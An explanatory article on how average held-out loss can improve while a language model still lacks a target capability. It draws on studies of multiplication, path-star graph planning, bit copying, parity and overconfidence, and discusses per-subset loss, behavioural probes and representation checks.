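# When validation loss improves but the model has not learned the target capability

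## What a held-out loss measures and three ways to check it

A held-out loss, or validation loss, is a machine-learning model's average error on data kept out of training. Developers track it during training and use it to choose between models. The loss falls as the model's predictions improve overall, but the model may still lack a skill the developers wanted, because the loss averages the few predictions that need that skill with the many that do not.

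*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-layer transformer trained to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers, writing each eight-digit product starting from the units. Its loss on the first two digits it wrote, and on the last one, dropped to near zero almost at once. When training levelled off, the network got about 81% of individual digits right. It got only about 1% of whole products right, on both training problems and unseen ones, and a twelve-layer network did no better.

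### From one token to an average

A language model works on tokens: the words, word pieces or single characters into which software cuts a text. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

ℓₜ = −ln q(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and q is the model's probability. The cross-entropy is the mean of ℓₜ over all the tokens in a text, and "loss" alone usually means this mean. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token that the model gave probability 1 has a loss of 0, one at probability 1/2 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one at 1/1000 has a loss of 6.9. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka suggests using an untrained model's loss as a reference point for the high end of the scale. An untrained model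 spreads its probability about evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens, so its loss starts near ln V, which is about 10.8 for OpenAI's early model GPT-2, with its 50,257 tokens.

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean loss, e^L. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Because e^L increases with L, perplexity and loss rank models in the same order. Some researchers prefer bits per byte because it allows comparison between models with different tokenizers. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion as the loss divided by ln 2, multiplied by the number of tokens per byte of text. At four bytes per token, a loss of 2.8 nats is about 1.01 bits per byte.

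The held-out set is usually a fixed sample of text. *Byte Language Models* uses one from the training of OLMo 3, an open language model. That set has 18,523 documents from web crawls, books, scientific papers, Reddit, code and Wikipedia. Developers compute the loss on such a set for each checkpoint, a copy of the network's parameters saved during training.

During training, and again when developers compute the held-out loss, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, which researchers call teacher forcing. In actual use, the model continues from its own output, and as Raschka notes, one poor choice can lead it into an unfamiliar context. Teacher forcing prevents this by supplying the correct token after a bad prediction. In the multiplication task, the loss on the fifth digit therefore measures how well the model predicts that digit when given the correct first four.

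### Why developers rely on it

Held-out loss is easy to compute because it needs raw text but no answer key. Every token contributes to it, so it changes more smoothly than the score on a test of a few hundred questions. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, attribute perplexity's popularity to this convenience, since it is available when no other measure is easy to compute. Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026), in *When Mean CE Fails*, call mean cross-entropy the standard validation metric for language models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it as the primary measure and task accuracy as corroboration, on the grounds that single task scores vary too much in models of 150 million parameters.

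There is also good evidence that the loss often predicts ability. *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide from Hugging Face, which trains open models, says the loss alone can be enough to judge many choices of network design. It also describes cases where the loss is less reliable. Training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to guess, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. Losses can't be compared across different tokenizers. Some changes affect mathematics or reasoning in particular, and their effects "get washed away in the average loss".

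Developers also use a held-out measure to decide which checkpoint to keep and when to stop. A common rule, early stopping with patience, ends the run once the measure has failed to improve for a set number of passes through the data and keeps the best checkpoint so far. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested such rules on image and tabular classifiers, comparing several losses with direct measures of the task such as accuracy. No criterion was best in every case. When they ran training to its full length and chose a checkpoint afterwards, selecting on the task measure often did as well as or better than selecting on a loss. When the same measure also decided when to stop, the task measure could do worse than a loss. So even developers who can measure the target capability directly have some reason to monitor the loss.

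Automation has made this choice matter more. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent run 700 experiments in two days on the training of a small language model. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this loop that keeps an edit to the training code if and only if it lowers the held-out bits per byte, without a person checking what else the edit did.

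*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss as a pass/fail threshold instead. Its agents try to make a small language model more efficient in one of nine ways, and a result counts only if the model stays below 1.05 bits per byte and within certain resource limits. One search cut the memory the model holds for each active request from 33,790 kibibytes to 1. The model still met the loss threshold, but a threshold on average loss does not test whether a model with so little working memory can retrieve a detail from the start of a long text.

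### The loss as a weighted sum

The arithmetic behind this worry is short. Sort the held-out tokens into groups, say those that need a certain skill and those that do not. Let wₛ be the share of tokens in group s and Lₛ the mean loss within that group. Then

L = Σ wₛ Lₛ

with the sum running over all the groups. Nothing here is an approximation; it is the same average with its terms in a different order. But it shows that the most a skill can ever contribute to the loss is its share of the tokens times what the model loses by not having it.

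Suppose 1% of tokens require the skill, and a model without it narrows each of them down to five equally likely options. Its loss on each of those tokens is ln 5 = 1.61 nats. A model that learns the skill perfectly reduces this to zero, which lowers the mean loss over all tokens by 0.01 × 1.61, or about 0.016 nats. Suppose also that the other 99% of tokens start at a mean loss of 3.00 nats, and that ordinary progress in spelling, grammar and common phrases could lower that by 0.1.

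| Model | Loss on the other 99% | Loss on the 1% | Mean loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.00 | 1.61 | 2.986 | 19.8 |
| Learns only the skill | 3.00 | 0 | 2.970 | 19.5 |
| Improves only on the rest | 2.90 | 1.61 | 2.887 | 17.9 |
| Does both | 2.90 | 0 | 2.871 | 17.7 |

A developer who sees the loss drop by a tenth of a nat cannot tell from that drop whether the model learned the skill. The model that still guesses even has a clearly lower loss than the one that learned the skill and nothing else. A single training run could also move from the second row to the third, losing the skill completely while its held-out loss improved by 0.083 nats. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* treats a difference of 0.05 nats as worth only one or two percentage points of average task accuracy. In this example, fully learning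 the skill lowers the loss by only a third of that difference.

Average loss does sometimes track a rare skill. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tests whether small language models can still define rare words after quantization, which compresses a network by storing each weight in fewer bits. Across nine heavily compressed builds, the rise in perplexity and the loss of definitions had a rank correlation of 0.96. Compression damages everything at once, so higher loss on common tokens also indicates damage to rare ones. But perplexity did not show at what level of compression a model could no longer define rare words, or which of two models with the same perplexity could define more of them. The weighted sum explains both findings, because the average is a fair guide to a small group of tokens only when the loss on that group changes along with the loss on the rest.

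### How this differs from overfitting

Overfitting is the familiar way for training to fail. The model fits its training examples ever more closely while its predictions on unseen text stop improving, so the training loss keeps falling and the held-out loss levels off or rises. Early stopping is meant to catch this. In the cases discussed here, the held-out loss keeps falling, so a rule that stops training when it rises never triggers. A larger held-out set from the same source doesn't help, because it only measures the same average more precisely. The multiplication network was not overfitting, because it did as badly on the problems it had trained on as on new ones.

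Held-out loss can also rise while a model's answers get only slightly worse or even improve, so showing that a skill is missing takes separate evidence. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 120 invented facts and tested it with fresh phrasings of the questions. Between the fifth and the twelfth pass through the data, the mean held-out loss rose by 60%, a usual sign of overfitting, but the share of questions the model failed rose only from 12.4% to 15.2%. A few very badly predicted tokens had raised the mean, while the median token's loss stayed near zero. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes ordinary next-token models whose held-out loss rose while their scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving. Those scores depend only on whether the right option gets a higher probability than the wrong ones, and that gap kept widening.

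### Three checks

The most direct check is a behavioral probe, a test built so that only a model with the target capability scores above a known baseline. A simple probe uses minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in a word or so, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) count a model as correct when it assigns higher probability to the text with the right version, so a model with no preference scores 50%. A score well above that baseline shows that something in the model tracks the right answer on these items.

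Interpreting a probe's score requires knowing the baseline and knowing that no simpler strategy beats it. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) found that older models stayed at 19–20% on four-choice mathematics questions, where guessing gives 25%, while their loss on the task fell by 31% with size. Marín reads the shortfall as a systematic pull toward wrong answers. But with only 250 questions, guessing alone would scatter scores by nearly three points either way, so the safer reading is that the probe detected no skill. A model can also score at chance because of the question format. Hugging Face says that models early in training struggle to pick a lettered option, and that comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers gives a signal sooner.

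Per-subset loss is the cross-entropy averaged over selected tokens only, which is one Lₛ in the weighted sum. In the multiplication task, the tokens can be selected by position alone. Bai and colleagues plotted the loss for each of the eight digits and found that the loss on the third digit eventually fell, as it had for the easy digits, while the loss on the fourth to the seventh plateaued. The fourth digit, for instance, depends on the sum of four digit products plus the carry from earlier columns.

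A positive result is a subset loss well below the loss from guessing, so a decline alone is not enough. In Marín's experiment, the loss on the mathematics questions fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats. If the model has to name one of four letters, giving each letter equal probability yields a loss of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so even a loss of 2.1 is not evidence of knowledge.

This check requires a way to label the relevant tokens, which many skills lack. Prins and colleagues took labels from existing linguistic tests and measured how much of the difference in perplexity between two paired texts came from the words relevant to the test. Those words accounted for at most half of the difference on tests of grammatical agreement and of animate versus inanimate subjects. They doubt that the approach applies to a test of social stereotypes, since a model may have to weigh the whole sentence. Guo and colleagues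 offer a rough substitute that needs no labels: reporting the median and 95th percentile of the token losses alongside the mean. The mean and median agreed on 96% of comparisons between checkpoints among small story-writing models that differed only in size, learning rate or training time, but on 51% among models trained to imitate another model's outputs. When the two disagree, a developer can infer that the losses on some tokens are moving in the opposite direction from the rest, but not which skill those tokens belong to.

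The remaining check is to compare the network's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) with those of a reference model known to have the skill. Bai and colleagues trained a reference network of the same size on examples that at first spelled out the intermediate steps, then removed those steps a few at a time until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got every test product right. The researchers then used a simple linear formula to estimate the running sum for each column, carry included, from each network's activations. The estimates were far more accurate for the network that could multiply. When the researchers added a training term that rewarded the original network for representing this sum, its accuracy reached 99%, which is strong evidence that the sum was what it had lacked.

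That comparison was possible because the researchers knew which quantity to look for. Representation similarity requires less prior knowledge, since it only involves feeding both networks the same inputs and computing a single number for how similar their activations are. It still requires a trustworthy reference model. A high score would show that the two networks organize those inputs in much the same way, which suggests a shared method but doesn't prove that either network uses it to answer. A low score is harder to interpret because two networks can reach the same answers by different computations.

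## Path-finding on star-shaped graphs

In the multiplication task, several digits in the middle of each product stayed hard to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task with only one hard token, always in the same place. We can therefore calculate how low the loss can go while the model still lacks the skill.

### The task and its shortcut

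A graph here is a set of numbered points, called nodes, joined by one-way links, called edges. In a path-star graph, d separate paths of equal length lead out from one center node. The model receives the edges in random order, then the center and a goal, which is the last node of one of the paths. It must write out the path from the center to the goal.

Suppose a small graph has two paths from node 7, one running 7, 31, 4, 90 and the other 7, 58, 12, 66. The model's input might list the edges as 12→66, 7→31, 4→90, 58→12, 7→58, 31→4, followed by the center 7 and the goal 66. The right answer is 7, 58, 12, 66. The easy way to find it is to start from the goal. Only one edge leads into 66, from 12, and only one leads into 12, from 58, which is next to the center. Reversing that chain gives the answer without tracing the other path.

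Teacher forcing gives the model an even easier way to predict most of the answer. When the model predicts 12, its input already contains the true previous node, 58, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 58 and copy the number at the other end. It can then use 12 to find 66 in the same way, and neither step uses the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues to stop.

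The lookup fails only at the node after the center. Two edges begin with 7, so that node could be 31 or 58, and the edges near the center don't show which one leads to the goal. To choose correctly, the model has to trace the path between the goal and the center before it writes anything. This lookahead is the target capability, and one node in each answer depends on it.

### What the loss would show

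Bachmann and Nagarajan report accuracies, not losses, so the losses here are a calculation and not a measurement. Take five paths, node labels from 0 to 99 and a path length of five. Their path length counts the center, which leaves four nodes to find. (The model also writes the center at the start of its answer, but the prompt gives it away, so the sum leaves it out.) A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 100 labels has a loss of ln 100 = 4.61 nats per node. Now suppose the model has learned to copy perfectly, and has learned that the first node must be one of the center's five neighbors, but not which one. Three nodes cost nothing and the first costs ln 5 = 1.61 nats. The mean is

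(1.61 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.40 nats

The loss has fallen by 91%. The model now predicts 80% of nodes correctly when given the true earlier nodes. When it has to write whole paths by itself, it gets 20% of them right, the same as picking a path at random.

The same sum for other graphs gives the losses below. The last column is the accuracy that Bachmann and Nagarajan measured for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained transformer.

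| Paths | Path length | Calculated loss (nats per node) | Fall from ln 100 | Accuracy from guessing | GPT-2 Large's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.17 | 96% | 50% | 48.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 0.04 | 99% | 50% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 91% | 20% | 19.4% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.58 | 87% | 10% | 10.3% |

Longer paths lower the average loss per node without making the model any better, because they add nodes that it can copy. In the weighted sum described earlier, this reduces the weight on the one node that matters. A developer who saw a loss of 0.04 nats per node would have little reason to suspect that the model was in effect choosing that node at random from two options.

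These figures assume that the model gives each neighbor equal probability. With more training, it may memorize the first node for each training graph, and then it tends to be confident on new graphs too, usually about the wrong neighbor. Suppose it puts 96% on one of the five neighbors and 1% on each of the others, and is still right one time in five. Its average loss on the first node rises from 1.61 to 3.69 nats, and the mean over the four nodes rises to 0.92. Early stopping would then restore the checkpoint with a loss of 0.40, which also gets 20% of paths right.

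### Testing what the models had learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained each model on 200,000 graphs of one shape and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. Only the labels and the order of the edges differed, so nothing in the test was out-of-distribution. Besides GPT-2 Large, they used a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. They trained until the models fitted the training graphs perfectly, and continued for up to 500 passes through the data with the models that needed less compute, but the skill did not appear late. On the graphs in the table, the two smaller models also scored within two percentage points of chance. With twenty paths, they had trouble fitting even the training data, and accuracy was between 0 and 3.5%.

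A score near 1/d shows that the skill is missing but not what the model does instead. To find out, the researchers supplied a random neighbor of the center as the first node and let the model continue. With five paths, this node was wrong four times in five. The models followed it outward to the end of its path at least 99.5% of the time, wherever the goal was. This confirms the copying. It doesn't rule out lookahead, because even a model that had found the right path could only legally continue outward from a wrong node, but the accuracy of about 1/d on the first node does.

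This failure also differs from the compounding of small errors, a more familiar complaint about next-token prediction. At an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 200 tokens contains a mistake about 87% of the time. Here, the model fails at the first node. When the researchers gave the small transformer the correct first node, it wrote the rest almost perfectly, even on paths of length 40. A procedure that checks each step and backtracks after a mistake could help with compounding errors, but it can't recover a plan that the model never learned to make.

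Two changes to the training show that the models can learn the task. In the first, the model writes the path backwards, from goal to center. Every node then has a single predecessor to look up, and all three models scored above 96% on graphs with up to ten paths. This shows that they can read and follow the edge list, but not that they can look ahead, because the reversed task doesn't require it.

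The other change, teacherless training, tests lookahead more directly. It replaces the true earlier nodes in the input with a dummy token, so the model cannot copy from them. With this change, GPT-2 Large learned four of six graph shapes almost perfectly, including those with five and ten paths of length five, and scored zero on the other two. The small transformer learned only the easiest shape, and Mamba learned none. In a run that Bachmann and Nagarajan followed node by node, GPT-2 Large got the later nodes right earlier in training than the first one, which is consistent with working back from the goal. The same network could therefore learn the first node on the same graphs once the shortcut was removed.

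They suspect that stories pose a similar problem, because a writer has to plan a twist before setting it up. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

### Is teacher forcing to blame?

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute this to lost training signal. Once the model can copy, the later nodes have almost no loss left, so training on them no longer helps it learn how the path fits together. Only the first node still provides a useful signal, and the model gets no partial credit on it. To get it right, the model must chain several lookups from the goal back to the center, and if one of them is wrong, the answer is usually wrong too. With ten candidate operations for each of five steps, only one of 100,000 combinations works. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that the search takes exponential time under certain assumptions.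 They also list exceptions, one of which is relevant here. Every step in this task is the same lookup, so a model already inclined to repeat one operation would have only ten candidates to try.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, reproduced the failure with two million training graphs and then questioned the explanation. In one experiment, the model had to predict only the first node, so it had nothing to copy. It failed to learn the task in all eleven runs at each setting, from two paths to five. The final version of Bachmann and Nagarajan's paper includes the same result. Both papers therefore agree that copying does no direct harm but leaves the model with a one-node problem that is hard in its own right. Frydenlund asked why that problem should be so hard when the prompt states the goal and the edges contain everything else needed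 to solve it.

Part of the difficulty comes from shuffling the edges. When Frydenlund kept the edges of each path together and in order, and put the question before the graph, an ordinary left-to-right transformer with teacher forcing learned the task in every run, even though copying was just as easy as before. With the edges shuffled, moving the question to the front did not help. When a left-to-right model processes an edge, it can use only what came earlier in the list, so edges in arbitrary order are awkward to join up. Training does not find weights that solve the task, although Frydenlund proved that they exist by writing a solution in RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer layers.

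Overfitting also contributes to the failure. The training set almost never contains the same graph with two different goals, so the model can fit its examples through chance associations between node labels and answers. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with other goals, then used teacher forcing to train a transformer that processes the whole graph in both directions before answering. It learned the shuffled task in some runs, such as three of eleven with three paths. A larger model, which processes the question, graph and answer slots together and was trained to fill in masked nodes, succeeded in nearly every run.

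The left-to-right transformer never learned the task, but adding the copies changed its loss curves. Without them, its training and validation losses diverged, a sign of overfitting. With them, the two losses stayed together in all eleven runs at each setting from three to five paths, so that sign disappeared even though no run learned the task.

Frydenlund concludes that the failure comes from combining teacher forcing, a left-to-right model and shuffled edges, and doubts that it affects tasks without those conditions. This seems to be the better explanation of the evidence on learning. However, the teacherless results show that richer supervision can make a left-to-right model succeed, so the lost training signal probably contributes to the failure. Under either explanation, validation loss can improve without the model learning to find paths, as long as copying is easy and the first node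 is hard to predict.

### Training on more than the next token

If training lacks a signal about later nodes, one remedy is to make the model predict them early. In multi-token prediction, the model trains with extra output layers that predict tokens two or more places ahead, then generates text without those layers. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With 500,000 training graphs, predicting one additional token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the number of training graphs.

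They then removed the shortcut by using binary trees, where the path forks at every step, so the previous node no longer determines the next. Next-token training now improved with more data, as expected if the shortcut had been holding it back. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so preventing the shortcut cannot be its only benefit.

Huang and colleagues explain the rest of the benefit for a simplified two-layer transformer and paths of three nodes. The extra output reads directly from the first layer and has to predict the goal, so its loss trains that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then find the edge that leads into the goal. Under next-token training, the training signal reaches the first layer only through a second layer that has not learned anything yet, and it pushes the first layer's attention away from the goal. The proof fixes several of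 the network's weights in advance, so it is best taken as an explanation of a small case, though a standard eight-layer model showed similar attention patterns.

Multi-token prediction is less dependable on larger graphs. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2026) compared several training methods on 300,000 graphs with 30 possible labels. Predicting four tokens at once solved three of four graph shapes but scored 19.5% on five paths of length five, which is about chance. The paper's own method trains the model on an easier task, ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear without predicting their exact positions. It reached 100% on all four shapes. Next-token training scored 0.1% on the largest shape, far below the 20% expected from guessing a path, so the model was not writing valid paths there and its loss was probably high.

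In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) applied the extra prediction to the transformer's internal state. A small additional network takes the current state and the next token, and predicts the next state. For this to work, the transformer has to keep information in its state that will matter later. They tested three graph shapes in the original setup, with 200,000 graphs and 100 labels. The largest shape had seven paths of length seven. The method came close to 100% on all three, while multi-token prediction did not solve them all.

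The same researchers also trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on ordinary web text, where plain next-token training had the lowest held-out loss. Its perplexity was 10.52, compared with 10.88 for next-latent prediction and 11.00 for multi-token prediction, both looking two steps ahead. Average accuracy on eight language tests ranged only from 58.7% to 59.2% across the three methods. A developer who chose between these models by perplexity would pick the training method that fails on star graphs, and would find little reason in the language test results to change that choice.

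### How many steps a model can discover

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) looked for the point at which ordinary next-token training stops working. Their models had to give only the first node, without writing any reasoning, and each model they trained was given graphs of a single depth. Depth here is the number of nodes on each path after the center, so depth 4 corresponds to Bachmann and Nagarajan's path length of five.

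| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth above chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The Qwen models are open models from China, and the two GPT models are from OpenAI. The researchers could not fine-tune the March 2026 model GPT-5.4, and they switched off its hidden reasoning. The small transformer's limit explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2024 results. It could discover paths only up to depth 3, and Bachmann and Nagarajan's shortest paths had depth 4. Making the transformer deeper or wider did not help.

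In the table's last column, a model counts as reaching a depth if it clearly beats chance for at least one number of paths. By this lenient standard, Qwen3-32B reached depth 5, although it succeeded with four and five paths but not with two, three or ten. GPT-4o trained on only 100 graphs, so it might reach greater depths with more data. The limits also vary with the training setup. Zuhri and colleagues' next-token model was about nine times the size of the small transformer here, but it did no better than chance on three paths of length three, which need no more lookahead than the smaller model managed.

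Xu and colleagues also recorded the small transformer's learning curves, which have two stages. First, the model learns to name some neighbor of the center, and accuracy on the validation graphs levels off at 1/d, the guessing baseline. In the second stage of a successful run, the model learns the whole strategy almost at once, so accuracy jumps to nearly 100% and the validation loss drops sharply. In a failed run, accuracy stays at 1/d, and the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, because the model is memorizing its training graphs. With ten paths, the small transformer did not complete even the first stage.

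A developer who watched only the loss would see real progress in the first stage and might well stop at the plateau. Comparing the plateau with the loss expected from guessing can help reveal the problem. If the model outputs only the first node, a plateau at ln d suggests that it is guessing among the neighbors. When the model writes the whole path, the same guessing produces a plateau at ln d divided by the number of nodes in the path, which is easy to mistake for a small remaining error.

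Finding the strategy seems much harder than carrying it out. Models trained on depth 5 beat chance at depths up to 8, while models trained directly on depth 6 never did. When Xu and colleagues let the models write the path backwards from the goal before answering, all the Qwen models learned the task within about 20 training updates, even at depth 20. They then trained the small transformer to write the steps and removed them a few at a time, much as Bai and colleagues had done for multiplication. On graphs with two paths, it then reached depth 6 without writing any steps.

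Mixing short and long paths in training is an easier route. Xu and colleagues cite work by Saparov and colleagues (2025) in which small transformers trained on such a mixture looked at least 15 steps ahead almost perfectly. The model learns a single lookup from the short problems and only has to repeat it more times for the longer ones. This is an implicit curriculum, since the easy cases prepare the model for the hard ones without anyone ordering them. It also fits the exception that Bachmann and Nagarajan allowed for models biased toward repeating one operation.

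Xu and colleagues see the limits as mildly good news for AI safety. If models can't discover long plans without writing out their reasoning, they have to put more of it where people can check it. Xu and colleagues leave open whether the same limits hold outside star graphs.

They also measured how much of the model's attention to the edge list fell on the path to the goal in successful and failed runs. In failed runs the share was about 1/d, which is what equal attention to all d paths would give. In successful runs with three or more paths it was well above that, and with four or five paths the attention moved layer by layer from the goal back toward the center. With two paths the share was about one half whether or not the model had learned the task, so it could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones, though accuracy could. The researchers suggest that with only two paths, a model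 can follow one outward and switch to the other if it misses the goal.

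## Bit copying, parity and preference pairs: lower loss without more correct answers

The models that failed on star graphs could easily copy most of each path. Veličković and colleagues show that a model can have a low loss and still fail even when copying is the whole task. Their model receives a string of bits followed by a stop symbol and must reproduce the string, so 01010| should produce 01010. Each string has exactly one correct copy, so it is easy to compare the loss with the number of correct answers.

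### One wrong bit in a long string

The theorem covers left-to-right transformers whose position embeddings, the numbers that encode each token's position, meet a technical condition called compactness. Most commonly used embeddings meet it. The theorem also assumes that the model always outputs the more probable bit, and that its software keeps every probability slightly above zero, so no single bit can have an infinite loss.

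Suppose the model correctly copies every prefix of some infinite bit string α, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds 1/2 by at least a fixed margin. Then for every long enough prefix of α, there is a string β of the same length that the model copies wrongly. The difference between the mean losses on the prefix and on β approaches zero as their length grows. If the model is certain of every bit of α, its mean loss on these wrongly copied strings also approaches zero.

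The proof starts from a continuity result that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. If two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost the same. Let β be the first N bits of α with one bit flipped. For large N, one bit is a tiny fraction of the input, so the model's output probabilities for β are almost the same as for α. Every bit of α still has a probability above 1/2, so the model outputs α, which is wrong at the flipped position. The loss there is high, but averaging divides it by N.

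For example, suppose the model gives each bit of α a probability of 0.999. When the input is β, it gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001, so the loss on that bit is 6.9 nats. The mean loss is 0.008 nats over 1,000 bits and 0.002 over 10,000, although both copies are wrong.

Veličković and colleagues compute this loss using the model's own output as the earlier text. Teacher forcing would put the correct flipped bit into the input, which could also disturb the prediction of the next bit, but averaging would dilute two errors just as it dilutes one. The gradient, which determines how training changes the network, shrinks along with the loss on β, so further training on β does little to correct the mistake.

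Beyond a certain length, for every string of N bits that the model copies confidently, it miscopies all N strings that differ from it by one bit, because the flipped bit can be anywhere in the string. The theorem does not give the length at which a particular model starts to fail.

A test of the prediction compared a string of zeros with the same string with its last bit changed to 1. It used two models, a small transformer trained to copy up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. In both, the output probabilities for the two strings moved closer together as the strings grew. The probability of writing the final 1 collapsed, while the mean losses on the two strings converged. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to end its answer early. The test is severe because placing the 1 correctly requires counting the zeros, so it doesn't show how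 often Gemma would miscopy ordinary text. Averaging can hide errors in the same way when developers measure perplexity on long documents.

### Confidence and accuracy

Dilution requires a long answer, but a less accurate model can have the lower loss even on questions with a single yes-or-no answer. Suppose a model always gives its chosen answer a probability of 1 − γ, and the other answer the remaining γ. Call 1 − γ its confidence, and let a be the share of questions it gets right. When the model is right, its loss is −ln(1 − γ). When it is wrong, the correct answer had only probability γ, so the loss is −ln γ. The mean is

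L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

| Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 0.714 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.765 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.551 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 |
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 |

A developer who chose by loss would pick a model with 80% accuracy and confidence 0.8 over one with 90% accuracy and confidence 0.6. The second model is right more often, but its lower confidence means a higher loss on each correct answer. The same developer would reject a model whose accuracy had improved from 50% to 70% if its confidence had also risen from 0.6 to 0.9.

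Veličković and colleagues also work out how accurate a more confident model must be to match an existing model's loss. If the existing model has loss L and the new one gives its rejected answer probability γ′, setting the two losses equal gives the break-even accuracy:

a′ = (L + ln γ′) / (ln γ′ − ln(1 − γ′))

For the cautious model with 90% accuracy, L is 0.551. A model with confidence 0.8 has a lower loss than this if its accuracy is above 76%. To have a lower loss than the coin-flipping model with confidence 0.6, a model with confidence 0.9 needs accuracy above 72%. As confidence approaches 1, the break-even accuracy approaches 100%, because a single mistake made with complete certainty gives an infinite loss. At confidence 0.999, a model with 90% accuracy has about the same loss as one that gives both answers equal probability.

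For a given accuracy, the loss is lowest when confidence equals accuracy. The 90% model then has a loss of 0.325 and the 80% model 0.500, so the more accurate model has the lower loss. In this simple setting, a developer could therefore correct the comparison by rescaling each model's confidence on separate data before computing the loss. Real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so rescaling can't guarantee that the more accurate model will have the lower loss. It may also fail on data from a new source, where the right amount of confidence is different.

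### Parity on longer strings

Veličković and colleagues looked for this problem in a transformer trained on parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule is simple, but transformers trained on short strings do not easily generalize to longer ones. The researchers trained the model on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 updates, saving a checkpoint every 100. They tested each checkpoint on unseen strings of the lengths used in training and on 128-bit strings, recording the mean loss and the micro-F1 score, which amounts to accuracy on this task.

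On familiar lengths, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so checkpoints with lower loss nearly always scored higher. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher loss tended to score higher. The checkpoint that scored best on the long strings had one of the worst losses there. It was also among the most confident, so its remaining mistakes added a lot to its loss, as the formula would suggest.

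All the checkpoints came from one training run, so the strong correlation on familiar lengths partly reflects loss and score both improving as training goes on. The positive correlation on long strings means that choosing a checkpoint by its loss on those strings would have been worse than ignoring the loss, even though loss was an excellent guide on short strings. It does not mean that any checkpoint had learned parity for long strings.

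### Rising loss with rising accuracy

Overconfidence can also raise the held-out loss of a model that is getting better. The effect is clearest when developers run short of text and train on the same data many times. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), transformers trained repeatedly on fixed samples of web text reached their lowest validation loss after roughly 9 to 14 passes, and then the loss rose. Larger models reached their lowest loss sooner. A developer using early stopping would end the run at that point.

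That can be too early, since the next-token models in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their held-out loss began to rise. The researchers trained one of these models, with a billion parameters, for 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens and recorded its average loss on right and wrong options separately. At the first measurement, after 3,600 updates, the right options already had clearly lower loss. Both losses later rose, but the loss on wrong options rose faster. If the loss on a right option goes from 2.0 to 2.6 nats while the loss on its rivals goes from 2.2 to 3.2, the model has become better at choosing the answer even though it predicts the text less well.

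The same paper compared training data of low, medium and high quality. Better data improved the benchmark results, but the models trained on medium-quality data had the lowest validation loss. The researchers attribute such mismatches to the models' overconfidence on some stretches of text, which they suspect matters little when those stretches don't affect the answer. They also report that benchmark scores eventually fall with more repetition, usually long after the validation loss has begun to rise.

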